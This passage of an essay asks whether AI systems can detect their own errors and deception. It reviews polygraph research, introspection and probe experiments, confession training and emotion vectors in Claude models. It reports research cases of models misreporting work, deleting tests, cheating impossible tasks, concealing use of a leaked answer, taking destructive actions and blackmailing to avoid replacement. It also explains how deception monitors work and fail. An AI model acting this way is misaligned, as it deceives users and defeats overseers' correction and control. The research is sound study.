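Here $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them. Suppose there are four options, and a model gives 0.97 to a wrong one and 0.01 to each of the others, including the right one. Its accuracy on the question is 0.01, but its consistency is about 0.88.

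Whether the predictions followed accuracy or consistency more closely depended on how familiar the questions were. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy and 0.84 with its consistency. On medical topics that weren't in its training, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Across all the models and question sets, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the predictions followed consistency.

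On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the score it would get by guessing. Its actual accuracy was far lower on many questions because it consistently chose the same wrong option, and it often predicted high accuracy on those questions.

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect these errors from its own internal state, because a falsehood it has learned thoroughly from its training text can produce the same state as a fact. The models they studied were small and answered without written reasoning, so a larger model that works through a problem might find a contradiction. But Liu and colleagues describe research in which reasoning models reinforced their own mistakes through flawed reflection.

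Emotion wouldn't obviously help with such errors. A feeling of doubt that depends on conflicting answers or a difficult search would also be absent when the same wrong answer comes easily every time. The model that answers "Sydney" ten times might have learned to give this answer a low rating if it had trained on its own results for similar questions about capitals. Otherwise, the warning has to come from an outside source, such as an atlas.

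## Can a system notice its own deception?

In principle, a model should find it easier to notice deception from the inside than a confident error. A model that writes "Sydney" to mislead someone about Australia's capital already has the right answer, whereas a model that has thoroughly learned that Sydney is the capital needs an outside source to discover its mistake.

To deceive someone is to cause them, or try to cause them, to believe something that one takes to be false. This depends on what the speaker believes, whatever the facts are:

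| | Believes | Says | True? | Matches belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and right | Canberra | Canberra | yes | yes |
| Honest mistake | Sydney | Sydney | no | yes |
| Ordinary lie | Canberra | Sydney | no | no |
| Lie that happens to be true | Sydney | Canberra | yes | no |

A fact-checker would object to the second and third answers and accept the fourth. To notice its own lies, a system needs access to its belief, its statement and the mismatch between them. An honest mistake involves no such mismatch, so even a perfect deception alarm would not go off.

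Self-deception can also remove the mismatch. A man who wants to think his drinking is under control may dwell on his sober days until he believes it. When he tells his doctor he is fine, he is saying what he believes. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves because having no lie to hide makes them better at deceiving others. An alarm could have helped this man only while he was still avoiding the evidence.

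Comparing what a system believes with what it says isn't quite enough to detect deception, because a speaker can mislead without saying anything false. Someone selling a car she bought yesterday can truthfully say that it has never broken down on her. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, distinguishes asserting only what one believes from not creating false impressions. The seller meets only the first standard. To notice what she is doing, she has to compare her belief with what the buyer will conclude. An actor, on the other hand, says false things without deceiving anyone, as does a language model writing lines for a villain. An alarm that responded to every sentence the model took to be false would constantly go off when there was no deception.

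### What a polygraph detects

People usually know when they are lying without relying on bodily signs such as a racing heart. If emotional signals from the body were a good guide to deception, we would expect lies to produce a distinctive bodily reaction. Polygraph examiners look for such a reaction by recording breathing, sweating, heart rate and blood pressure. In a common version of the test, they compare a person's reactions to a question about a crime ("Did you take the money?") with reactions to a vaguer question that makes almost anyone uncomfortable ("Have you ever taken something that wasn't yours?"). Examiners expect guilty people to react more to the first question and innocent people to react more to the second.

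The US National Research Council found in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) that polygraph tests had a median AUROC of 0.86 across 52 laboratory datasets and 0.89 across seven datasets from real investigations. The council called this well above chance but well below perfection, and thought accuracy in ordinary practice was almost certainly lower.

The council also found that no bodily response is unique to lying. An innocent woman who is afraid that nobody will believe her may react to the question about the money as strongly as a thief who is afraid of getting caught. The vaguer question is meant to solve this problem, but it works only if she finds it more threatening than the question about the money. The council considered the theory behind this comparison weak.

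These errors matter most when liars are rare. The council imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, with a polygraph that had an AUROC of 0.90. A threshold that caught eight of the spies would also flag 1,598 innocent people, so only about 0.5% of the people flagged would be spies. A stricter threshold would flag only 39 innocent people but miss eight of the ten spies.

*Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (Iacono and Ben-Shakhar, 2019) found that the council's conclusions still held. The quality of the research had changed little since.

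Another technique, the concealed information test, checks for recognition instead of asking whether someone is lying. For example, examiners show a suspect several possible murder weapons and look for a stronger reaction to the real one. In *Orienting versus inhibition in the Concealed Information Test* (2016), klein Selle, Verschuere and colleagues motivated some participants to hide what they recognised and others to reveal it. Skin conductance increased for the familiar items in both groups, but the changes in heart rate and breathing typical of the test appeared only in people who were hiding something. So the skin response, which is also the main evidence for somatic markers, seems to indicate that something is significant to a person, not that the person is deceiving anyone.

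A polygraph's accuracy depends on what an examiner can infer from bodily reactions, but the person taking the test may not use those reactions to recognize that she is lying. A calm liar can fool the examiner while knowing that she is lying. This is a reason to doubt that people notice their own lies through arousal, though it doesn't rule out some subtler feeling.

### Can models read their own states?

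A language model could have information about a lie without being able to use it. Lindsey planted concepts in a model's activations to test whether it could report anything about its internal states, which is a more basic ability. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed about 20% of the planted concepts and never reported one when none had been planted.

Lindsey requires a report of this kind to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes. The model also can't have inferred that state by reading its own output. It should represent the state internally, as in "I am having a thought about bread", and not just have an impulse to write "bread". Lindsey didn't demonstrate this last condition directly.

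To test whether planting a concept simply makes the model more likely to answer yes, Lindsey planted the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose normal answer was no. The model didn't say yes any more often. But it did much worse without a hint about what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, planting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, and only two of the 50 replies suggested the model had noticed the concept. If a model's warning signal works mainly when someone asks the right question, it will miss many problems.

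Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to what a deception alarm would have to do. Lindsey made it look as if Opus 4.1 had answered "bread" where the word made no sense. When asked about it, the model described the answer as an accident. But when Lindsey planted the concept of bread in the activations from before the answer, the model accepted the word as intentional. It was apparently comparing what it had written with a record of what it had been about to write.

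This check compares a statement with an internal state, which is part of what noticing a lie requires. However, the state was more like an intention than a belief. A liar intends to say what she says, so her lie would pass this check.

### Follow-up experiments

Later training affects whether models can do this. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested the open model OLMo 3.1 32B at several stages of its training. The model's hit rate was 11.5 percentage points below its false-alarm rate after training on examples of good answers, but 9.8 points above it after training on pairs of answers in which one was preferred. The subject of the pairs hardly mattered, and none of this training was about introspection.

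The experiments also revealed part of the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. By default, certain features in the later layers push the model towards answering "No". Features in earlier layers respond to the planted concept and suppress these later features, and if the suppression is strong enough, the model reports that it has noticed something. This resembles an engineer's fault alarm, which goes off when enough evidence builds up against the default assumption that all is well.

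For pairs of concepts that the model was good at detecting, planting the difference between the two concepts and planting its exact opposite both triggered a report 23.3% of the time. If a single direction in the activations controlled the answer, at most one of the two should trigger a report, so the reports don't come only from some concepts pushing the model towards "Yes".

The researchers also removed the direction associated with refusing requests, because developers often train models to deny having thoughts. Gemma's hit rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false-alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. Gemma became much better at distinguishing when a concept had been planted, although most of its alarms would still be false if planted concepts were rare. A small trained adjustment added 75 percentage points to the hit rate on new concepts without increasing false alarms.

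Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that their model became much more sensitive after reading that AI introspection is possible. They also measured how much its answers revealed about which of nine concepts they had planted. Perfect identification would give about 3.17 bits of information, and prompting raised the figure from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. That is far from perfect, but a general sense of intrusion wouldn't reveal which concept was planted.

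Neurofeedback offers a different test. In neurofeedback, people see a measure of their own brain activity and learn to recognise or change it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues adapted the method in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (2025). They chose a direction in a model's activations, showed the model a series of sentences, and labelled each one by how strongly it had activated that direction. The model then had to predict the label for a new sentence.

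Models improved with more examples, and they did better when the direction had a clear meaning, such as the difference between moral and immoral behaviour. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity. Even this may overstate their ability, because if the labels follow the morality of the sentences, a model could learn them by reading the sentences, without monitoring its activations. This would also explain why directions with a clear meaning were easier.

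None of these experiments involved deception. A model might detect a planted concept because it doesn't fit the context. But a lie the model produces itself may fit the context perfectly, leaving nothing abnormal to detect.

### Reading a model from outside

Researchers have had more success detecting a model's deception themselves. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and another came from simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, including one in which the model hid insider trading from its manager.

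The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across tests. When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. This is far more accurate than the polygraph, and the probe doesn't rely on arousal. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still thought it insufficient as a robust defence.

Later tests were less encouraging. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) assembled *Liars' Bench*, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models. Existing detectors, including probes, consistently failed on some kinds of lie. They had particular trouble when the lie couldn't be identified from the conversation alone, which is where a detector that reads activations would be most useful.

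A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information related to its deception, but not that the model uses this information. Similarly, a thermometer can reveal a fever that the patient hasn't noticed. For a system to notice its own deception, the signal must be able to change what the system does. If developers connected the probe to the model so that a high score made it stop and reconsider, the model and probe together would have such a signal, even if the model alone did not.

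Some external measurements of a model's internal states test whether those states affect its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic scored Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states during safety tests. A state could score 6 or more out of 10 only if the evidence connected it to a particular choice or action. By this standard, awareness of being tested influenced the model in 43% of the transcripts. Such a score is better evidence that the model uses the information than a probe's score alone, though it concerns awareness of tests rather than deception and depends on another model's judgment.

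### The missing answer key

Anyone training or testing a deception detector needs examples of deception, and labelling them requires knowing what the model believed. Researchers can check a factual error against a reference such as an atlas, but no such reference exists for a model's beliefs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive.

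A wrong answer isn't enough to show that a model was being deceptive. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes an experiment in which Qwen 2.5 32B read 400 blog posts, reasoned about each author's gender, and had to choose an answer even if it was unsure. It chose the wrong gender 29% of the time. Some of those answers may have contradicted what the model had worked out, and others may have been bad guesses. Because the model was required to guess, it wasn't necessarily trying to mislead anyone even if it leaned toward the other answer.

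Psychologists studying deception need to know who is lying, so they tell some participants to commit a pretend theft and then deny it. Researchers can likewise tell a model to lie, but a probe might then learn to detect the instruction, or a model playing a role, instead of deception. It could score almost perfectly on these lies and still miss one the model tells without being asked.

A model sometimes states its beliefs in its chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before it answers. But models that learn what their overseers want to read may stop writing down what they are doing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. Redwood Research considers that model's reasoning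 significantly less trustworthy as a result.

A model's account of its work can also mislead readers who have the evidence in front of them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes reviewing programs that Claude Fable 5.2 had written and an automatic grader had marked as cheating. Fable's explanations at first made the grader look broken, but the numbers Fable described differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference changed what the code did. peralice calls this lying. That is a natural reading, but the mismatch doesn't establish that the model had the right numbers in mind when it wrote the explanations.

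It isn't clear that a model has only one belief about a given fact. It may answer "Canberra" when asked directly for Australia's capital, but "Sydney" in a conversation where everyone assumes the capital is Sydney. Anyone who calls the first answer its real belief has to explain why the second is deception rather than a different belief in a different context.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI also tried asking models to report their own misconduct. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. After GPT-5 Thinking answered, the researchers asked it for a separate report, or confession. The model had to list the instructions it was supposed to follow, assess whether it had followed each one, and mention anything it was unsure about.

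Another AI system scored the confession only for honesty, and that score didn't affect the reward for the original answer. Suppose a model cheats on a programming test and earns a reward of 1. If admitting this reduced the reward to 0, training would discourage confessions. When the two rewards are separate, the model keeps the 1 and earns an additional reward for an honest confession. OpenAI requested confessions on a random share of the model's ordinary training tasks rather than building special traps.

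The researchers then ran 12 tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as cheating or breaking instructions. In 11 of them, the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved, and the average was about 74%. On average, 4.4% of responses contained misconduct that the model didn't confess. That figure is low partly because it counts all responses, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. The 74% is more informative for judging an alarm because it is a hit rate.

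Training improved the confessions only modestly, so the model could already report much of its misconduct when asked. Many of the failures seem to have happened when the model was confused about whether it had done anything wrong. Confessions should therefore be much better at exposing deliberate deception than honest mistakes.

A model can confess without introspecting in Lindsey's sense, by rereading its reasoning and actions and describing what it finds, as an outside auditor could. If the transcript shows that the model deleted a test and then reported success, an accurate confession will alert the user, however the model arrived at it. But rereading won't reveal a lie that left no trace in the text. The judge would also struggle to reward an honest confession of such a lie, because it couldn't tell whether the confession was true.

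Training of this kind can also go wrong. Anthropic deliberately built six models to behave better when they thought someone was watching, then questioned them during training about why they complied with instructions. Depending on the wording of the questions, the models learned either to answer honestly or to lie about their reasons, and the result could be better or worse than training without questions.

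Confessions also come after the user has the misleading answer, and they help only if someone reads them. An internal warning would ideally come earlier, while the model could still change its answer.

### When noticing isn't enough

Some models apparently have the information they need to notice their own deception in time. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) analysed 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents worked on software, and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent had to update a set of tests, failed to convert one, and deleted it. It mentioned "one test that I removed" in its reasoning, then wrote a summary that said the tests had been converted and left out the deletion.

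This agent had recorded both what it had done and what the job required, but it may never have compared the two. In other sessions, agents did identify the problem, reasoning explicitly that they shouldn't disable tests, but quietly disabled them anyway.

A training episode in Claude Mythos 5.2 is harder to interpret. In *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them*, N8 Programs (2026) explains that the model knew the published answer to a problem was wrong but suspected that the answer key would reward it anyway. (N8 Programs calls the model Fable 5.2, the name for the same underlying model with stricter safeguards.) The model had to choose between the answer it believed and the one more likely to be rewarded.

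The model also considered the argument that giving a dishonest answer now might protect its honesty later. Training strengthens whatever earns a reward, so if honest answers score badly, the model may become less honest. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model seemed to dismiss this argument but still gave the dishonest answer. Anthropic didn't judge the episode to be misaligned and saw no wider pattern of self-preservation, but it built a test for whether models try to protect their goals from training.

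It is debatable whether this was deception. The model gave an answer it took to be false, but it gave it to an answer key, which can't believe anything. Still, its reasoning contained everything that noticing a lie requires: a belief about the right answer, the answer it was about to submit, and recognition that the two differed.

The argument may have influenced the model even after the model appeared to reject it. The prospect of a higher score, which favoured the same answer, may have led to the choice instead. Possibly neither consideration in the written reasoning caused the choice. Researchers could investigate this by restarting the model many times from just before the decision, with and without the passage about protecting its honesty, and comparing how often it gives the expected answer.

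A simple rule could hold back any answer that the model had marked as false in its own reasoning, without making the model feel anything. Someone who thinks warnings require affect might still say that the model lacked guilt, or anything else that would make a false answer unpleasant to give. The frontal-lobe patients who could identify the bad decks but kept choosing from them seem to support this view. But people who feel guilty about lying often lie anyway, especially when they gain from it.

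Satellite navigation receivers avoid the problem in a similar way. When a receiver detects a dangerous error, it warns the pilot without weighing the warning against anything else. In the Mythos episode, the system that detected the mismatch also decided what to do about it, and it expected a reward for ignoring the mismatch.

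## Do the emotion-like representations in language models work as warnings?

A language model can represent an action as shameful and take it anyway. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's behaviour and risks, describes a training episode in which the model had to delete some files. A bug had left it without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. While it was considering this, a feature Anthropic had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. A feature is a direction in a model's activations, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it. The label may be too strong here, because emptying the files was a valid way to do the task. If the label is accurate, though, the model emptied the files despite representing something like guilt.

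An emotion-like representation could register danger in a situation, register that the model itself is failing, or help the model correct the failure. It might do one of these well and the others badly. Much of the evidence comes from Sofroniew and colleagues' study of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Finding an emotion vector

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, 12 on each of 100 topics. They ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is the average activation on its stories minus the average across all the emotions:

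$$v_{\text{afraid}} = \bar{a}_{\text{afraid}} - \bar{a}_{\text{all}}$$

Suppose a model had only two internal numbers, which averaged 5 and 2 on stories about fear but 3 and 2 across all the stories. The "afraid" vector would be the difference, (2, 0). Researchers could measure how active the vector was on a new text by reading the first number, and could steer the model by increasing it. Real activations contain far more numbers, and some of the differences between stories have nothing to do with emotion. To reduce the effect of those differences, Sofroniew and colleagues removed the main directions along which activations varied in emotionally neutral text.

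Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the directions along which the 171 emotion vectors differed most. The first ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. Across the 45 emotions that also appeared in a study of people, the first direction correlated with human ratings of valence (0.81) and the second with ratings of arousal (0.66). They didn't find this very surprising, since even a simple analysis of the emotion words might reveal a similar structure. The correlations show that the vectors capture what people mean by emotion words, which a model could learn without being in any emotional state.

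The valence result isn't specific to Claude. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on two small open models and found that the highest correlations with valence were 0.76 and 0.83. Correlations with arousal were less consistent, reaching 0.45 when one model had written the stories but only about 0.2 when the other had. The researchers didn't steer either model, so their results can't show whether these vectors affect behaviour.

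### Registering danger

In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' tests, a user writes that they have just taken some Tylenol (paracetamol), feel great and want help getting more. The dose is a safe 1,000 mg in one version and a life-threatening 8,000 mg in the other. The "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, mainly in the later layers, where the model had combined the number with the rest of the message. The user sounds equally cheerful in both versions, so the vector was responding to the danger rather than the user's mood. The difference was still pronounced just before Claude's reply.

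Other vectors respond to things that are merely out of place. When a user asked Claude to review an attached contract but hadn't attached one, the "surprised" vector spiked as Claude's reasoning got to the missing contract.

These vectors vary with whether something is wrong, and they may also shape the reply. Across eight messages, the vectors' activity just before Claude answered correlated at 0.87 with their activity during the answer. But the "terrified" vector doesn't explain how Claude recognised the overdose, because some part of the model had to identify 8,000 mg as too much before the vector could respond to it. The idea that people detect their own mistakes by feeling bad about them has the same problem.

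### Registering one's own failure

The overdose endangered the user, but Sofroniew and colleagues also tested what happens when the model itself is in trouble. They gave Claude coding tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, Claude had to write a function that summed a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. Activity of the "desperate" vector was low during this attempt and rose after each failure. Claude then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property that allowed a shortcut, which wouldn't work for lists in general. The activity spiked when Claude considered cheating this way, and subsided after the shortcut passed the tests.

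The vector had therefore tracked whether Claude was passing the tests rather than whether it had done the task. The sign of trouble had faded even though Claude still hadn't written a function that worked in general.

The same thing happened when Claude Mythos Preview tried to prove an inequality that can't be proved. According to Anthropic, the "desperate" vector rose during genuine attempts and fell when the model settled for a trivial case by setting some of the variables to zero. It spiked again when the model doubted that even this would work. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect final proof.

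Fernández Velasco and Loev's account of human feelings, in which valence reflects expected progress, would predict this pattern. A vector that behaves this way can show that a model is stuck, but it will miss a mistake the model is confident about.

Some emotion vectors do change when the model notices its own mistake. In roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, Mythos Preview intended to write one word or number, wrote another, and then repeatedly failed to correct it. Anthropic averaged the activations from 40 of these episodes. Vectors such as "stubborn" and "outraged" spiked at the first wrong answer and stayed high until the model recovered, while "safe", "content" and "calm" dropped and stayed low. This resembles the frustration of someone who has pressed the wrong key, but it is hard to tell whether the vectors changed before or after the model detected the mistake. The model's own angry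 text may also have kept the vectors active.

*Do bots feel bad?* describes a more general candidate for a failure signal. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov trained a small language model to navigate a maze in which some squares earned a reward and others a penalty. They found a direction in its activations that seemed to indicate how well the model was doing relative to its goals. Pushing the activations towards the bad end made the model less confident that its answers to factual questions were correct and more likely to refuse requests.

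That is closer to a warning about the model's own answers, since it connects doing badly with doubt. But the researchers measured this direction on maths problems just after telling the model whether it was right, so the response doesn't show that the model could detect the error itself. And a drop in confidence helps to separate wrong answers from right ones only if it is larger for the wrong ones.

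### When the response makes things worse

The "desperate" vector in Claude has been active both when it worked harder and when it cheated, much as a student who realises she is failing an exam may do either. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, Nicole Rust describes a coding session in which the vector became active as Claude used up its computing budget. Claude then reasoned that it needed to be efficient and carried on with the remaining tasks. Rust thinks the vector guided this helpful response, although its activity alone doesn't prove that.

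The evidence for the harmful response is stronger, because it comes from steering. On the impossible coding tasks, Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. Some of the extra cheating came with methodical reasoning that showed no sign of desperation. Subtracting "calm" also increased cheating, but with outbursts in capital letters.

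In another test, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The "desperate" vector spiked as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided to blackmail him. Sofroniew and colleagues ran this test on an earlier, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The released model rarely blackmails anyone.

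The snapshot chose blackmail in 22% of trials across similar scenarios. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that steering it towards desperation and away from calm raised this rate to 72%, while steering it the opposite way reduced the rate to 0%.

Calm doesn't always make a model behave better, however. Anthropic studied an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview that sometimes took destructive actions while coding, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. Relaxed states made these actions more likely.

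| Model | Situation | Steering | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | impossible coding task | towards "desperate" | more cheating |
| Sonnet 4.5 | impossible coding task | towards "calm" | less cheating |
| Sonnet 4.5 snapshot | threat of replacement | towards "desperate", away from "calm" | blackmail rises from 22% to 72% |
| Sonnet 4.5 snapshot | threat of replacement | away from "desperate", towards "calm" | blackmail falls from 22% to 0% |
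| Mythos Preview, earlier version | coding work | towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" | less deliberation, more destructive actions |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | coding work | towards "frustration" or "paranoia" | more deliberation, fewer destructive actions |

Anthropic suggests that positive states push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it stop and think. Without steering, destructive actions also tended to follow higher activity in positive vectors and lower activity in negative ones. Negative states can therefore help prevent destructive actions. In the blackmail test, too, reducing the "nervous" vector made blackmail more common.

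But negative valence doesn't consistently restrain the model's behavior. *Do bots feel bad?* notes that adding either the "happy" or the "sad" representation reduced blackmail. Adding "anger" increased blackmail at moderate strength, but at high strength the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. These effects seem to depend on the particular emotion and on what the model can do about its situation.

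Amplifying a warning signal can also make bad actions more common, depending on how strongly it is amplified. When Mythos Preview went looking for login credentials it hadn't received, strongly amplifying a feature that Anthropic calls "unsafe and risky code" made the model stop and refuse. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, and refusals became dominant only at higher strengths. Anthropic's explanation is that weak activity brings the forbidden idea to mind, while strong activity brings out its negative connotations.

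Pushing Han, Chalmers and Izmailov's model towards the bad end of the scale caused a different problem. The model attempted corrections whether or not there were errors. It interrupted sound reasoning, reported mistakes that it couldn't locate, and repeatedly questioned its own work.

This fits how the vectors arise, since a model learns from human writing what desperate people tend to do, and they sometimes cheat. That process does not ensure that the response will fix the problem. In the coding task, cheating did fix the problem the vector was tracking, because the tests passed.

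### An alarm for someone else

Even if the vectors don't help a model correct itself, people could monitor them. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a spike in desperation or panic could trigger closer scrutiny of a model's output. This could catch cheating even when the text reads as calm. Anthropic already uses something similar in training, where signs of negative affect have helped it find and fix badly framed tasks.

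False alarms are a problem. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector also became active when the model was only reading the executive's desperate emails. When Anthropic used features to flag training transcripts, it had to discard groups in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction. Readings can also change with how a question is asked. *fable and mythos model welfare* reports that the emotion readings of a later model, Mythos 5, became more joyful and less fearful when a question was introduced as coming from Anthropic's model welfare team.

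Missed problems may be a more serious weakness of these vectors as warnings. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that the vectors may not represent emotions at all, and might instead represent the structure of the model's situation, such as how many options it has left or whether anyone is watching. People describe situations like these in emotional language, so vectors extracted from emotional stories would partly reflect them. On this reading, the "desperate" vector becomes active when the model has no way forward and falls when any way appears, even a dishonest one, so it could fail to warn of the dishonesty.

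Peiris points out that in Mythos Preview, steering towards character traits such as "perfectionist" or "cautious" had the same effect as steering towards frustration. This is easier to explain if all of these interventions put the model in a situation that calls for care. Peiris also finds it odd that the "satisfied" vector rose during a wrong proof, but this is weaker evidence because people are often satisfied with wrong answers.

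The two readings differ most on concealment. In one episode, Mythos Preview accidentally saw the answer to its task, used it, and reported a wider margin of error than it needed to avoid looking suspicious. Features related to avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active, but Anthropic's account of the episode doesn't include the emotion vectors, which Peiris proposes checking. If they didn't change while the model was hiding what it had done, an alarm based on them would miss some of the behaviour that developers most need to catch.

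### Concepts or emotions?

Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude responds flexibly to the emotional significance of a situation, and they don't think an emotion requires a body or a conscious feeling. They object that emotions do more than represent a situation. When someone is afraid, their attention narrows, their decisions speed up, and they become ready to act, and these changes last as long as the episode does. In their view, Claude's vectors change what it writes in the same way any other information in the conversation would, without reorganising how it thinks. They conclude that Claude has learned to represent *concepts* of emotions.

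They also argue that the vectors are too consistent. In people, the same emotion can involve quite different brain activity from one occasion to the next, whereas Claude seems to have one pattern for each emotion. This is the weaker part of their case, because Sofroniew and colleagues produced each vector by averaging over more than a thousand stories. Averaging would give a single pattern even if the individual instances varied a lot.

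The claim about reorganisation is harder to assess. Goldenberg and Gross say that the model's computation has a fixed structure for every token it produces, and that nothing like a narrowing of attention occurs. But a fixed structure doesn't rule out such narrowing, because a language model recalculates for every token how much weight to give each earlier part of the text. Fear could in principle shift that weight towards a threat. *Do bots feel bad?* notes that the main studies of valence in language models haven't tested for such biases.

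The steering results for Mythos Preview also count against the objection. Steering toward frustration or paranoia made the model deliberate more before acting, so it changed how the model reaches a decision as well as what it writes. But steering toward traits like "perfectionist" had the same effect, so the change isn't specific to emotion. It also falls short of the lasting change across several systems at once that Goldenberg and Gross ask for.

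The best-supported objection is that the state doesn't last, and some of the support comes from Sofroniew and colleagues. They found that the emotion vectors are mostly local, meaning that they represent the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming text. If Claude writes a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's at the end.

Local activity can still have lasting effects. In one test, two prompts described a couple's anniversary party in identical words, but the relationship had been going well in one and badly in the other. In the later layers, the "happy" vector still differed between the two versions during the description of the party. Claude can also draw on its earlier activations when it writes a new token. In one of Mythos Preview's longest episodes, a broken tool returned nothing 847 times in a row, and the "desperate" vector built up gradually.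 This might be a mood, or each new failure could have triggered the vector again, as could the comments the model was writing in its code, such as "This is getting desperate." To test this, researchers could interrupt a failing model with an unrelated question and see whether its answer changes, since a bad mood should carry over to the new question, as it often does in people.

Persistence matters less for a warning than for an emotion. A warning only has to last until something acts on it, and a smoke alarm works without any record of past fires. Claude's emotion vectors last long enough to influence the next thing it writes.

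### Are language models clean test cases?

Language models still count as systems without affect if affect means a bodily reaction. But anyone who thinks something *like* affect is necessary can now cite the emotion vectors as evidence that these models have it, or have borrowed it from the people who wrote their training text.

Choosing a simpler language model doesn't solve the problem. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that steering with emotion directions produced measurable changes in all nine models tested. One was the smallest GPT-2, an early text predictor not trained to act as an assistant. Learning to predict human writing may be enough to produce these representations.

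However, a model may have emotion vectors without using them to notice its mistakes. The steering experiments show that adding a vector can change behaviour, but not that the model normally depends on it. *Do bots feel bad?* describes a direction that Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma 3 27B. Steering with it could make the model choose tasks it would otherwise avoid, but removing it left the model's ordinary choices essentially unchanged.

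Researchers could run the same kind of test on warnings by removing the emotion vectors from a model and checking whether its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones. If the AUROC, which measures that separation, stayed the same, those vectors would not be necessary for the signal, and the model would be a much better example of a warning without affect. If it fell, researchers would have to check that they hadn't damaged the model in some other way, since removing the "afraid" vector might also remove information about danger.

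Until someone does this, a language model's ability to predict when it is likely to be wrong is weak evidence for either side. The satellite navigation receiver is a clearer test case because it was not trained on human writing.

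## Must a warning be felt, or have something at stake, to work?

An aircraft's satellite navigation receiver detects faults reliably, and nobody thinks it feels worry. Some philosophers and scientists would say this proves little, because the receiver checks for problems that engineers chose in advance and has nothing to lose if the aircraft crashes. They would argue that a system without emotion, or with nothing at stake, couldn't work out for itself what to treat as a problem, and that nothing it detected would be a mistake from its own point of view.

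### Knowing what to worry about

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa argued in 1987 that people need emotions to pick out what is relevant. Majeed, in *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*, explains his argument. A person knows a vast number of facts and could draw countless conclusions from them, but only a few bear on the situation at hand. Reason can't find those few by checking everything, because this would take too much time and effort, and would never finish if the possible conclusions are infinite. Yet people usually focus on what matters almost at once, so something other than reason must make the selection, and de Sousa thinks it is emotion.

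Majeed illustrates the problem with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a robot facing a ticking bomb wastes time considering everything it knows, whereas a frightened person would look for the door.

De Sousa thought emotions do this by working like perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them, because what the person knows doesn't change what they see. Fear can also be unaffected by most of what a person knows, which makes it fast. Majeed replies that emotions can be useful even when knowledge affects them. Dennett's robot, for example, would need to remember where the exits are and that bombs are hard to defuse. In Majeed's view, emotions direct attention by presenting some things as good or bad. They do this faster and are harder to override when background knowledge doesn't affect them, which also explains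 why they sometimes mislead people.

The argument's last step is its weakest. People need some quick way to select what is relevant, but it needn't be emotion. Seager describes de Sousa as proposing that emotional response is nature's solution to the problem, and engineers may find others. Even in people, habits, learned skills and cues in the environment help to narrow the options. When a language model is asked for Australia's capital, its training has already shaped which associations the question activates, so it doesn't first check everything it has learned about cooking and chess.

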